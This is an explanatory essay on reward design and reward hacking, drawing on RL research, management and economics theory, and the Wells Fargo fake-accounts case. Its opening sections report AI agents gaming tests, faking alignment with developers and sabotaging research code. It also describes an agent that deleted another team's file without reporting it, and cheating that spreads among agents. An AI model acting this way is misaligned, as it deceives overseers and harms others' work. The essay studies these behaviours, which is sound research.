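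Anthropic studied the wider effects of such training in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through instructions or invented documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because a model could cheat on them. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also misbehaved in ways the reward had never encouraged, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious people and trying to sabotage research code.

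Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat-style conversations, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting helped. It still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely did not develop. This suggests that the damage depended on how the model interpreted cheating as well as on the reward itself. The researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it, so the experiment shows that a flawed test can have these effects, but not how often it does in ordinary training. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that further research published by Anthropic in August 2026 again found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

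### How often do finished models cheat?

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

Gray Swan counts other behavior besides fooling a test. Faisal describes an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. This did free up space, so a check that measured only disk space would have given the agent full marks.

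The differences between companies are smaller than the full range suggests. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less often than its Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% and its Opus 5.5 in 4.1% (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%). The tracker can therefore distinguish the best models from the worst, but probably not models ranked next to each other. Like METR's test of o1-preview, it covers finished models, not the rewards that trained them.

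*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that evaluates the result. Simple protective changes to the environment cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points without reducing success on the tasks. This was a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. But some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. The paper suggests that their training suppresses cheating only when they can solve the task honestly.

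Telling models not to cheat helps less reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited every run of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity puzzles. With no warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the puzzle honestly only 26.1% of the time, so more than a third of the passes were false. The strictest warning reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the models cheated more under some warnings.

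Cheating can also spread without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which could see their teammates' work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to copy. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. After seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A project that relies on tests may need to hide successful cheats from other agents as well as keep them out of the final product.

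### Is checking always easier than doing?

Designers can reward many hard puzzles because checking an answer is easier than finding it, but this isn't true of every hard task. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check 83 × 97 with one multiplication. The same is true of formal proofs, on a much larger scale.

Checking a solution is not always easier than producing it. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers takes one line to write, but it has 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need about 585 years. Somebody could instead prove the program correct, which is easy for one addition but usually hard for large programs. Hubert and colleagues mention CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof of correctness, and note that such proofs typically require extensive work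 from experts. No automatic method can handle every case either. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish.

Even in Go, only the result is easy to check. Checking whether the 40th move was the best one available may take as much skill as choosing it, which is why AlphaZero had to learn to judge positions itself.

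Cheating makes checking even harder, because the judge must also determine how the system got its result. Efroni (2026) observes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on people or language models to detect cheating, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This works well for measuring cheating, but it detects only the use of planted loopholes.

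Success is easiest to check when a mechanical procedure can verify the result, as with a factorisation or a proof. It is harder to check when it means the absence of something, such as a security flaw, and harder still when it depends on the future. For example, a manager can propose a second shop in a minute, but the owners may need three years to find out how it does. Even then, they can't observe how the company would have done without it.

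### Five tasks compared

The table compares five tasks on the properties that make digit recognition easy to reward.

| Task | Few possible answers | An agreed right answer | An immediate check | No effect on what comes next | Score out of the system's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading digits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Go | No | Yes, on who won | At the end of the game | No | Yes |
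| Formal proofs | No | Yes, once the statement is fixed | Yes | No, within a proof | Yes, unless the checker has a bug |
| Code with tests | No | Only on whether the tests pass | Yes, for what the tests cover | No | Often not |
| Running a business | No | No | No | No | No |

Digit recognition is the only task in the table with few possible answers, but having many doesn't make Go or proofs hard to reward. In Go, moves also can't be checked immediately, and each one changes the next position. AlphaZero can still learn the game because the return includes later results and a computer can quickly play a whole game, then start again.

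For code, the first damaging failure is in the second column. Everyone can agree that the tests passed and still disagree about whether the program is good. The failure in the last column makes this worse. Engineers can reduce that failure by protecting the tests, but protected tests still don't measure qualities that nobody wrote a test for.

A business fails in the same column and has fewer alternatives. It has no equivalent of the test suite that its owners would accept as even a partial definition of success, and no simulator accurate enough to replay the year a million times. Its manager can also affect the score directly, for instance by moving a cost into next year's accounts. Even if the accounts were honest and arrived instantly, the owners might disagree about whether the year was good. One might be satisfied with a record profit, while another might want to know why half the staff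 had left.

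## Can one number stand for everything a manager cares about?

Training needs a single number, so a designer who cares about both profit and staff has to combine them, which researchers call scalarisation. The usual method is to give each goal a weight and add up the results. For example, a shop's reward might be its profit in thousands of dollars, minus 20 for every employee who quits. The designer has then decided, perhaps without noticing, that keeping an employee is worth $20,000 of profit.

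Researchers disagree about whether one number can be enough. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that maximising a single numerical reward is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. They argued that this number can represent weighted combinations of goals as well as attitudes to risk. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a system acting in the real world should receive a separate reward for each goal. Silver and colleagues had treated methods with several rewards as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues argued that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list with one entry. A method that handles lists of rewards therefore also handles single rewards, but a method built for single rewards does not handle lists.

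### Three plans for a clinic

Suppose a clinic's owner scores three plans on speed and care.

| Plan | Speed | Care | Equal weights | 70% speed, 30% care | The lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Careful | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The balanced plan loses under both sets of weights, and it would lose under any others. If speed has weight w and care has weight 1 − w, the fast plan scores 10w, the careful plan scores 10(1 − w), and the balanced plan always scores 4. One of the two weights must be at least 0.5, so one of the extreme plans always scores at least 5. But an owner who thinks a clinic is only as good as its weaker side would judge each plan by its lower score, and the balanced plan would win with 4 against 0 for each of the others.

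On a graph of speed against care, the balanced plan lies below the straight line between the extreme plans, which passes through (5, 5). Vamplew and colleagues point out that a plan below such a line never scores highest under a linear weighting, even when no other plan beats it on both goals. A balanced plan at (6, 6) would lie above the line and score highest for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

A single number can avoid this limit if it isn't computed with weights. For example, the owner could use the lower of the two scores as the reward at the end of each year.

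The owner might also toss a coin every January to choose between the fast plan and the careful one. Over many years the clinic would average 5 for speed and 5 for care, beating the balanced plan on both, but no single year would be balanced. An owner who takes the lower score each year and then averages gives the coin toss 0 and the balanced plan 4. An owner who averages each score first and then takes the lower one gives the coin toss 5 and the balanced plan 4. Both could describe their goal as "maximise the worse score", but the first would choose the balanced plan and the second the coin toss. A patient who gets careless treatment in a fast year has good reason to prefer the first owner's method.

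### What a single number requires

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals as maximising the average total of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out when this is true in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories (records of everything that happened) and between gambles on histories. Under their assumptions, a suitable reward exists exactly when the preferences meet five conditions.

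1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: the choice between A and B stays the same if each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
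5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same event t to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, and this factor depends only on t.

The first four conditions come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that every history can be assigned a number u so that the better of two gambles always has the higher average u. The fifth condition lets a designer split that number into rewards for single steps. If step t is followed by the rest of the history h, then u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward for t and γ(t) is the weight given to the value of h. With γ = 1, a bad January lowers the value of the year by the same amount whatever happens in the other months.

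The clinic owner who averages first violates independence. This owner gives both extreme plans 0, so is indifferent between them. Independence then requires a coin toss between the plans to be no better than either, but the owner gives the toss 5. No reward has an average that ranks all three options as this owner does.

Violating independence isn't always foolish. A manager with one training place and two equally deserving nurses might prefer tossing a coin to choosing one. The usual defence of independence is that the fairness of the toss is part of the outcome, so "she got the place after a fair toss" differs from "she got the place". Independence then holds, but the designer has to reward fair procedures as well as results.

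An owner who puts care first and uses speed only to break ties violates continuity. Vamplew and colleagues use this kind of ordering as an example of a goal that no single number can represent. Such an owner would choose a one-in-a-million chance of slightly better care over a guaranteed end to all waiting. Few managers who say they put safety first would go that far, so a single number that gives care a very large weight may describe their goals better.

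Transitivity seems harmless for one person, but a group can violate it by voting. Suppose three owners rank the clinic's plans as follows:

- Fast, balanced, careful
- Balanced, careful, fast
- Careful, fast, balanced

Two of the three prefer the fast plan to the balanced one, two prefer the balanced plan to the careful one, and two prefer the careful plan to the fast one. Whichever plan scores highest on a single number, a majority would prefer another.

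For a person with complete and consistent preferences, the theorem mostly supports Silver and colleagues. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for turning such preferences into a reward, but it needs the preferences as input. Most clinic owners have never decided how many cancelled appointments are as bad as a small rise in the risk of a missed cancer, or made the many similar comparisons the algorithm would require.

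### Rewards without memory

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends on the current situation and action but not on what happened earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by such a reward. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The agent may go north, south, east or west forever, but no Markov reward makes these four policies better than all the others.

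In a simpler case, a shop owner wants to open on exactly one day of the weekend and doesn't mind which. Let the rewards be a for opening on Saturday, b for staying closed on Saturday, c for opening on Sunday and d for staying closed on Sunday. The two acceptable weekends earn a + d and b + c.

- Opening only on Saturday must be at least as good as opening on both days, so a + d ≥ a + c, which means d ≥ c.
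- Opening only on Sunday must be at least as good as closing on both days, so b + c ≥ b + d, which means c ≥ d.

So c = d, and the same reasoning gives a = b. All four weekends get the same reward, including the two the owner rejects.

The designer can fix this by adding memory. If the description of Sunday includes whether the shop opened on Saturday, the designer can reward the right combination. For the clinic owner who judges each year by its lower score, a system that receives a reward every month would need running totals for both goals. Extra care in February is worth much more after a fast, careless January than after a slow, careful one. A real manager would also need to remember promises, warnings and favours.

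To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in tiny environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The environments were too small to show how often the problem occurs in real jobs, but it does occur in tasks drawn at random as well as in contrived ones.

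The team also found an efficient algorithm that produces a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment and of the acceptable behaviour. Even then, a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A company that wants the same behaviour in all its branches may therefore need different rewards for different branches.

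Separate rewards can express more than a single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of fixed policies, some list of Markov rewards can characterise it. For the shop, it is enough to count days open and days closed and require each count to be at least one. Bowling and colleagues note that gaining this extra expressiveness means violating at least one of the five conditions.

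### Should a manager have one objective?

Management theorists have had much the same argument. In 2001 the economist Michael Jensen argued that a manager told to maximise several things at once has no objective. The instruction "maximise speed and care", for example, doesn't rank the clinic's three plans. Such instructions also make the manager hard to hold to account, because almost any decision improves something on the list. Jensen proposed that managers should maximise the company's long-run market value.

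In 1992, Robert Kaplan and David Norton instead proposed the balanced scorecard, which puts financial results next to measures of customers, internal processes and learning. Kaplan (2010) reports in *Conceptual Foundations of the Balanced Scorecard* that thousands of companies, public bodies and charities adopted it over the next 15 years. He writes that he and Norton had studied companies that created much of their value through intangible assets, and believed that companies had to measure these assets to manage them better.

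Jensen agreed that a scorecard could help managers understand what makes a company valuable, but he objected to using it to judge performance or set pay because it doesn't produce a single score. His objection also applies to training, since a reward function has to judge performance. But his own measure, the company's long-run value, isn't a usable reward either. Nobody can observe it when the manager acts, today's share price is only a proxy for it, and a public clinic has no shares.

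Multi-objective reinforcement learning postpones the choice of how to weigh goals against each other. In the version Vamplew and colleagues recommend, the system learns a set of policies that are best under different trade-offs. It then carries out the policy that fits the current trade-off, and an overseer reviews the results and adjusts the trade-off if necessary. Because the system has learned about each goal separately, it can change its behaviour almost immediately when priorities change, and it can report what it gave up to get a result. A system trained only on the total reward may have to learn again when priorities change.

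Vamplew and colleagues also argue for keeping the goals separate because the engineers who build a system are usually not experts in ethics or law, and may not be responsible for its use. Separate goals let other people see the trade-offs and change them. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. A system that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production could recognise its uncertainty and ask a person, or shut down if nobody answers. If the parrot flies straight into the machinery, the system has to act immediately and report afterwards.

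Somebody still has to decide how to trade off the goals before the system acts. Keeping the goals separate makes that decision easier to see and revise, which seems a good reason to do it even if a single number would be enough in theory.

### How much driving is a crash worth?

Researchers who train driving systems already have to make such trade-offs. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) review 19 papers on the subject and argue that a good reward would cover progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone else.

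Researchers first tested reward functions for driving by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions for which the researchers could calculate both scores, seven gave the crash the higher score.

Suppose a reward function gives a car 10 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and subtracts 30 points for a crash. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 30 = 20 points, more than the 0 it would score by staying parked.

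Raising the penalty to 150 makes the crash worth −100 points, so the parked car now scores better than a guaranteed crash. But a car that completes one trip for every crash, driving 15 kilometres per crash, averages 0 points, the same as the parked car. The break-even distance per crash is the penalty divided by the points per kilometre. To hold a car to one crash per million kilometres, the designer would need a penalty of 10 million points.

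Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for the nine published rewards and compared it with the crash records of American drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver could still outscore a parked car. The teenager's record is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less, but neither fact explains a gap this large.

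The designers may have chosen low penalties because a system that can't yet drive well might respond to a severe penalty by never moving, and then it would never learn. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a system that already drives fairly well, or starting training with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. In the second case, the low penalty is a temporary aid to learning and isn't meant to reflect how bad crashes are.

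Even a simple goal such as progress can be hard to score. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the route completed. A taxi service that always drops passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but the researchers would much rather use the second. In the clinic example, the first owner preferred a reliable middle result to a gamble between extremes. Here the gamble is better, so a designer has to know which preference applies in each case.

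Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, so that the parts can be added without separate weights. Even the risk of death can be priced this way. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so reducing one person's risk of death by one in a million is worth $11.60. Other effects are harder to price, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still lists combining conflicting goals among the main difficulties in driving, along with differences between regions and weather conditions.

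### Thirty experts choose four numbers

Knox and colleagues asked how the researchers had arrived at their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a system, looked at how it behaved, and changed the weights or the goals until they were satisfied. Booth, Knox and colleagues later surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way.

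Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards. The participants, mostly graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning, had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The true objective was to keep the agent from being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants had to choose a reward for each of four conditions, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. The table shows the true objective next to one participant's choice.

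| Condition | True objective | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

The best policy under the participant's numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look sensible as a ranking of conditions from worst to best. An agent that does this gets about 0.3 per step, while an agent that goes to eat will sooner or later have to walk back hungry and thirsty, at −1 per step. The participant judged each condition separately, but training maximises the total reward. Most participants (83%) reasoned this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

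A majority of participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to express the task in at least one arrangement of the food and water. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. Participants could have avoided the problem by copying the true objective, which all the available algorithms could learn from, but all except one added extra hints.

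Trial and error also tied the rewards to particular algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier arrangements, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, the team tested 5,196 rewards with two settings for how heavily the algorithm discounts later rewards. A reward's rank under one setting was almost unrelated to its rank under the other (correlation 0.07). Good results in testing may therefore show only that a reward suits one algorithm.

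The study covered one toy problem, and an hour is a short time. But the participants had advantages that the designer of an automated manager would not have. They knew the true objective exactly, only hunger and thirst mattered, and they could train a new agent whenever they wanted.

Designers can test the weight given to a bonus before relying on it. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training search agents, which look up information before answering a question. The reward is the answer's score, from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of 0.25 times a measure of progress in finding the right material, also from 0 to 1. A perfect answer therefore always gets a higher reward than a worthless one, but an answer that scores 0.5 with the full bonus outranks one that scores 0.6 with none. Before using the combined reward, the researchers applied several weights to 3,840 saved attempts and counted how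 often the bonus reversed the order of two answers.

A clinic's owner could try the same check on pairs of past years if they could say which year in each pair was better. The check would not reveal a goal that nobody had thought to include, which in effect has a weight of zero.

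## What happens to the goals that the reward leaves out?

Suppose a clinic's reward counts the patients treated but not staff morale. Breaks and quiet shifts help morale but use time that could go to patients, so a system will cut them to raise the score, even though the reward doesn't penalize good morale. Economists had already studied this problem in people whose pay depends on a measure. The standard model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991).

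### A teacher with two duties

Holmstrom and Milgrom start from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents worried that they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure.

In the model, a teacher spends t₁ hours a week on basic skills and t₂ hours on thinking skills. The tests measure only t₁, so the school can pay a salary plus a bonus of α for each hour of t₁. The burden of the work on the teacher depends only on the total hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, because they don't mind it or even enjoy it.

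In an invented example, the teacher is happy to work 40 hours. Each hour beyond that is more of a burden than the last, and at 50 hours the teacher would need $10 to work one more. The value to the school is √(t₁t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the hours spent on each duty, so it is zero if the teacher completely neglects either one.

| Pay | Basic skills | Thinking skills | Value to the school |
|---|---|---|---|
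| Salary only | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 |
| Salary and a $10 bonus | 50 hours | 0 hours | 0 |

On a salary alone, the teacher doesn't care how the 40 hours are divided, so is willing to follow the school's instructions. With the bonus, every hour moved from thinking skills to basic skills earns the teacher $10 and takes no extra effort, so the teacher moves them all. The school gets ten more hours of work but loses everything it valued. A bonus of $1 would have had nearly the same effect.

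Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, in their model, if a job is worthless without its unmeasured part, a fixed wage beats any bonus. Earlier theories explained weak bonuses by workers' dislike of risk, but this result holds even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

The shift is so complete because an hour of one duty replaces exactly an hour of the other. Most duties compete less directly. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls two tasks substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements when it lowers that cost. If the school can measure basic skills perfectly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to

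α = B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is the value of another hour on basic skills, B₂ is the value of another hour on thinking skills, and d is the number of hours of thinking skills that each extra hour of basic skills displaces. If B₁ is $30, B₂ is $40 and d is a half, the best bonus is $10. At d = ¾ it is zero, and above that the school would do best to penalise the measured work. If the duties are complements, d is negative and the bonus should exceed $30.

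The fixed wage is hard to apply to machine learning because a reward that stays the same whatever the system does gives the training algorithm no information about which behavior is better. The closest equivalent may be to start with a model that already behaves acceptably and train it only lightly on the score.

### Splitting the job

Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to change the job. An employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong bonuses, and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weak bonuses or none. In the model this is best even if the two workers are identical. The first worker can then respond fully to the bonus without neglecting important unmeasured work, because that work belongs to the other worker. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), mentions a proposal to have some teachers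 specialise in soft skills and to exempt them from responsibility for test results.

In fast-food chains, a franchisee pays the chain at most 10% of sales and keeps the rest, while the manager of an almost identical restaurant owned by the chain typically gets no bonus on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the franchisee owns the restaurant's future value and so has a reason to protect it, but a sales bonus would draw the employed manager's attention away from it. The pattern fits the theory, though the two kinds of restaurant may differ in other ways.

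The remedy works only if the tasks can be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that producing a lot and producing it well often can't be separated, because the worker can always hurry. A shop could have one system count stock and another handle complaints, but it couldn't assign selling to one system and honesty in selling to another.

### An insurer and a bank

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updating a 1975 article) describes an insurance company in the eastern United States that gave its claims staff annual raises of 5%, 4% or 3%. At most two people in each section could get 5%. Nearly everyone else got 4%, and 3% was for gross negligence. On a salary of $40,000, excellent work was therefore worth an extra $400 a year, and terrible work cost $400. But anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the entire raise, usually $1,600. The raises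 therefore got the company attendance, although it was hoping for good work.

The rule measured even attendance only by proxy. It counted absences rather than days, so ten days at home counted the same as two. A worker close to a third absence could stay off sick until the first one was more than six months old.

The company also judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were paid too little but usually not when they were paid too much. New staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

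Kerr blames such schemes partly on managers' fascination with simple, quantifiable standards. Boettger and Greer (1994) reply in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible compromise. The multitask model allows for this if something other than the reward, such as professional pride or a supervisor, protects the second goal, but the insurer apparently had no such protection.

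Wells Fargo, an American bank, measured performance by sales. From 1998 it concentrated on selling more products to existing customers, a strategy it called "the foundation of our business model", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A Republican staff report for the House Committee on Financial Services puts the average at almost six products per retail customer. Head office measured branch managers' performance daily and tightened the targets. Employees responded by opening as many as 2.1 million accounts without telling the customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*.

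Holmström reports that the accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million in profit and cost customers an estimated $2.50 per account. The bank paid $185 million in penalties in 2016 and agreed to pay a further $3 billion in 2020 (Mallin and Doom, 2020, *Wells Fargo agrees to $3 billion settlement over fake accounts*). The sales targets left out the bank's reputation, and Holmström thinks the damage to it cost far more than the 2016 penalties.

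An internal investigation at Wells Fargo found a rise in sales manipulation in 2004, according to the House staff report. The bank fired 5,300 employees over five years for their sales practices. Its board says it learned that number only when the authorities announced the 2016 penalty, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. The firings left the sales targets in place, so the replacements had the same reason to cheat.

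The employees neglected an unmeasured duty and also faked the sales that the bank measured. Holmström has a version of the model for this. Let e₁ be real sales, each worth 1 to the bank, and e₂ be fake ones, worth nothing. The bank sees only the total, e₁ + e₂, and pays α for each sale. Suppose the employee's effort and discomfort, in the same units as pay, are e₁²/2 for real sales and e₂²/2 for fake ones. The employee then chooses e₁ = e₂ = α, and the combined gain to the bank and the employee is α − α², which is highest at α = ½. At α = 1, the employee receives the full value of each real sale, but the combined gain is zero because the total effort and discomfort equal the value of the real sales.

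### An AI system in the worker's place

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compared AI designers with people who write contracts, since neither can spell out everything they intend. Wang and Huang apply the multitask model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026). They assume that the quality of a result has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the system responds to the evaluation, and that it has limited effort to spend. They also assume that extra effort on a dimension always improves it, but by less and less.

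The system then behaves as if it gave each dimension a weight:

- Measured dimensions: λr + (1 − λ)w
- Unmeasured dimensions: (1 − λ)w

Here w is the weight the designers would give the dimension, r is its weight in the score, and λ is how much the score drives the system's behaviour. The remainder, 1 − λ, reflects how far the system has absorbed the designers' real goals by means other than the score.

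For example, a system that runs a shop might have 100 units of effort to divide between sales, which the score measures, and honesty towards customers, which it doesn't. The quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the owners value both equally, with w = 1 for each. If r = 1 and the score drives 80% of behaviour (λ = 0.8), the system gives sales a weight of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and honesty a weight of 0.2.

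The system puts effort wherever the next unit adds the most. The slope of √e is 1/(2√e), so the system stops moving effort when 1/√e₁ = 0.2/√e₂, which is when e₂ is 4% of e₁.

| | Effort on sales | Effort on honesty | Quality of sales | Quality of honesty | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the owners | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| What the system does | 96.15 | 3.85 | 9.81 | 1.96 | 11.77 |

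Measured quality rises by 39% while total value falls by 17%. An owner who looked only at the sales figures would think the system was a great success.

If ten dimensions are equally important, the owners want 10 units of effort on each, for a total value of 31.62. When the score still includes only one dimension, the system puts 73.5 units into that one and 2.9 into each of the others, which reduces the total value to 24.01, a loss of 24%.

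Wang and Huang prove that there is always some loss if the score has any influence and leaves anything out. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium and not a bug that developers can fix. But their theorem doesn't rule out making the loss too small to matter. In the two-dimensional shop, the loss is about 0.1% if the score drives 10% of behaviour instead of 80%.

Designers can also use the formula to predict which dimensions will suffer, by dividing the system's weight on each one by their own. Wang and Huang give the example of flattery. If the people who rate a chatbot's answers can't easily tell a pleasant error from an unwelcome truth, the score will overweight pleasing the user, and the system will put too much effort into it.

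However, one of their rules for using these ratios is wrong. They state that a measured dimension gets too little effort whenever the score gives it less weight than the designers do. Suppose the shop's score gives sales a weight of only 0.5. The system's weights are then 0.6 and 0.2, and sales still get 90 of the 100 units, although the owners want 50. Whether a dimension gets too little effort depends on how its ratio compares with the ratios of the others.

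### Do more tools make the problem worse?

AI agents increasingly work with tools such as web browsers, payment systems and databases. Wang and Huang argue that each new tool adds one dimension of quality for its own correct use and others for its use in combination with the rest. If a fraction a of all pairs of tools interact, then T tools produce at least

N = T + a × T(T − 1)/2

dimensions. The second term grows with the square of T, while they expect spending on evaluation to grow more slowly. Suppose every pair interacts and the developers can afford five checks per tool. With 10 tools, 50 checks cover 91% of the 55 dimensions. With 100 tools, 500 checks cover 10% of 5,050.

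The result depends heavily on a, the share of tool pairs that interact. If only one pair in ten interacts, the 500 checks cover 84% of the dimensions at 100 tools, and coverage falls to 10% only at about 1,000 tools. Wang and Huang need a to stay above some fixed level as tools are added. They argue that tools with no interactions would offer no advantage in combination. But a tool might interact with just a few others. A shop's payment system has to work with its accounts but perhaps not with its freezer alarm. If each tool interacts with four others, T tools produce 3T dimensions, and a budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools can keep up.

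Lower coverage also does not necessarily mean a larger loss. Wang and Huang infer from their first theorem that it does, but the theorem establishes only that some loss exists. The table extends the shop example, with one measured dimension throughout.

| Dimensions | Share measured | Loss if the score's weight stays fixed | Loss if the score keeps 80% of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 17% | 22% |
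| 6 | 17% | 25% | 51% |
| 10 | 10% | 24% | 62% |
| 100 | 1% | 7% | 88% |

In the third column, r stays at 1. Each new dimension adds a small weight that the system places on the owners' goals independently of the score, and with 100 dimensions these weights together far exceed the weight of the score. The loss therefore peaks at six dimensions and then falls. In the last column, r grows with the number of dimensions so that the score always makes up 80% of the total weight, and the loss keeps rising. The second assumption seems closer to training a system hard on a single score. Still, the claim that tools make hacking worse without limit needs an assumption of this kind, and Wang and Huang don't state one.

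Wang and Huang propose testing their prediction by giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the quality of its work on dimensions the evaluation doesn't cover. They have not run this experiment.

### Goals that improve together

The discussion so far has assumed that effort spent on sales does nothing for honesty. In practice, one piece of work often serves several goals, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Wang and Huang accept that this overlap weakens their result, but say the result still holds as long as some unmeasured dimensions are imperfectly correlated with the measured ones.

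The loss can be much smaller when effort on the measured dimension also helps the other. With two dimensions, suppose a fifth of the effort spent on the measured one also counts towards the other. The best division of 100 units then has a total value of 15. The system puts all 100 units into the measured dimension and gets √100 + √20 = 14.47, a loss of only 3.5%, compared with 29% when the two were unrelated. A shop that measures repeat purchases instead of sales might benefit in this way, because customers who feel cheated tend not to come back.

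A correlation between a rewarded goal and an omitted one protects the omitted goal only if it survives training. Bleach use normally goes with cleanliness, but a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain. Past data can show that two goals moved together under ordinary management, but that is weaker evidence than it seems of how they will move when a system optimizes hard for one of them.

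### Would one overall score help?

Wang and Huang reject judging the whole result at once, an obvious response to the shortage of checks. In this approach, a capable evaluator could read the full record of what an agent did and give it a mark out of 100, without listing dimensions or pairs of tools. They argue that a single score gives the system one dimension of feedback, so it covers one dimension of quality and loses as much information as possible.

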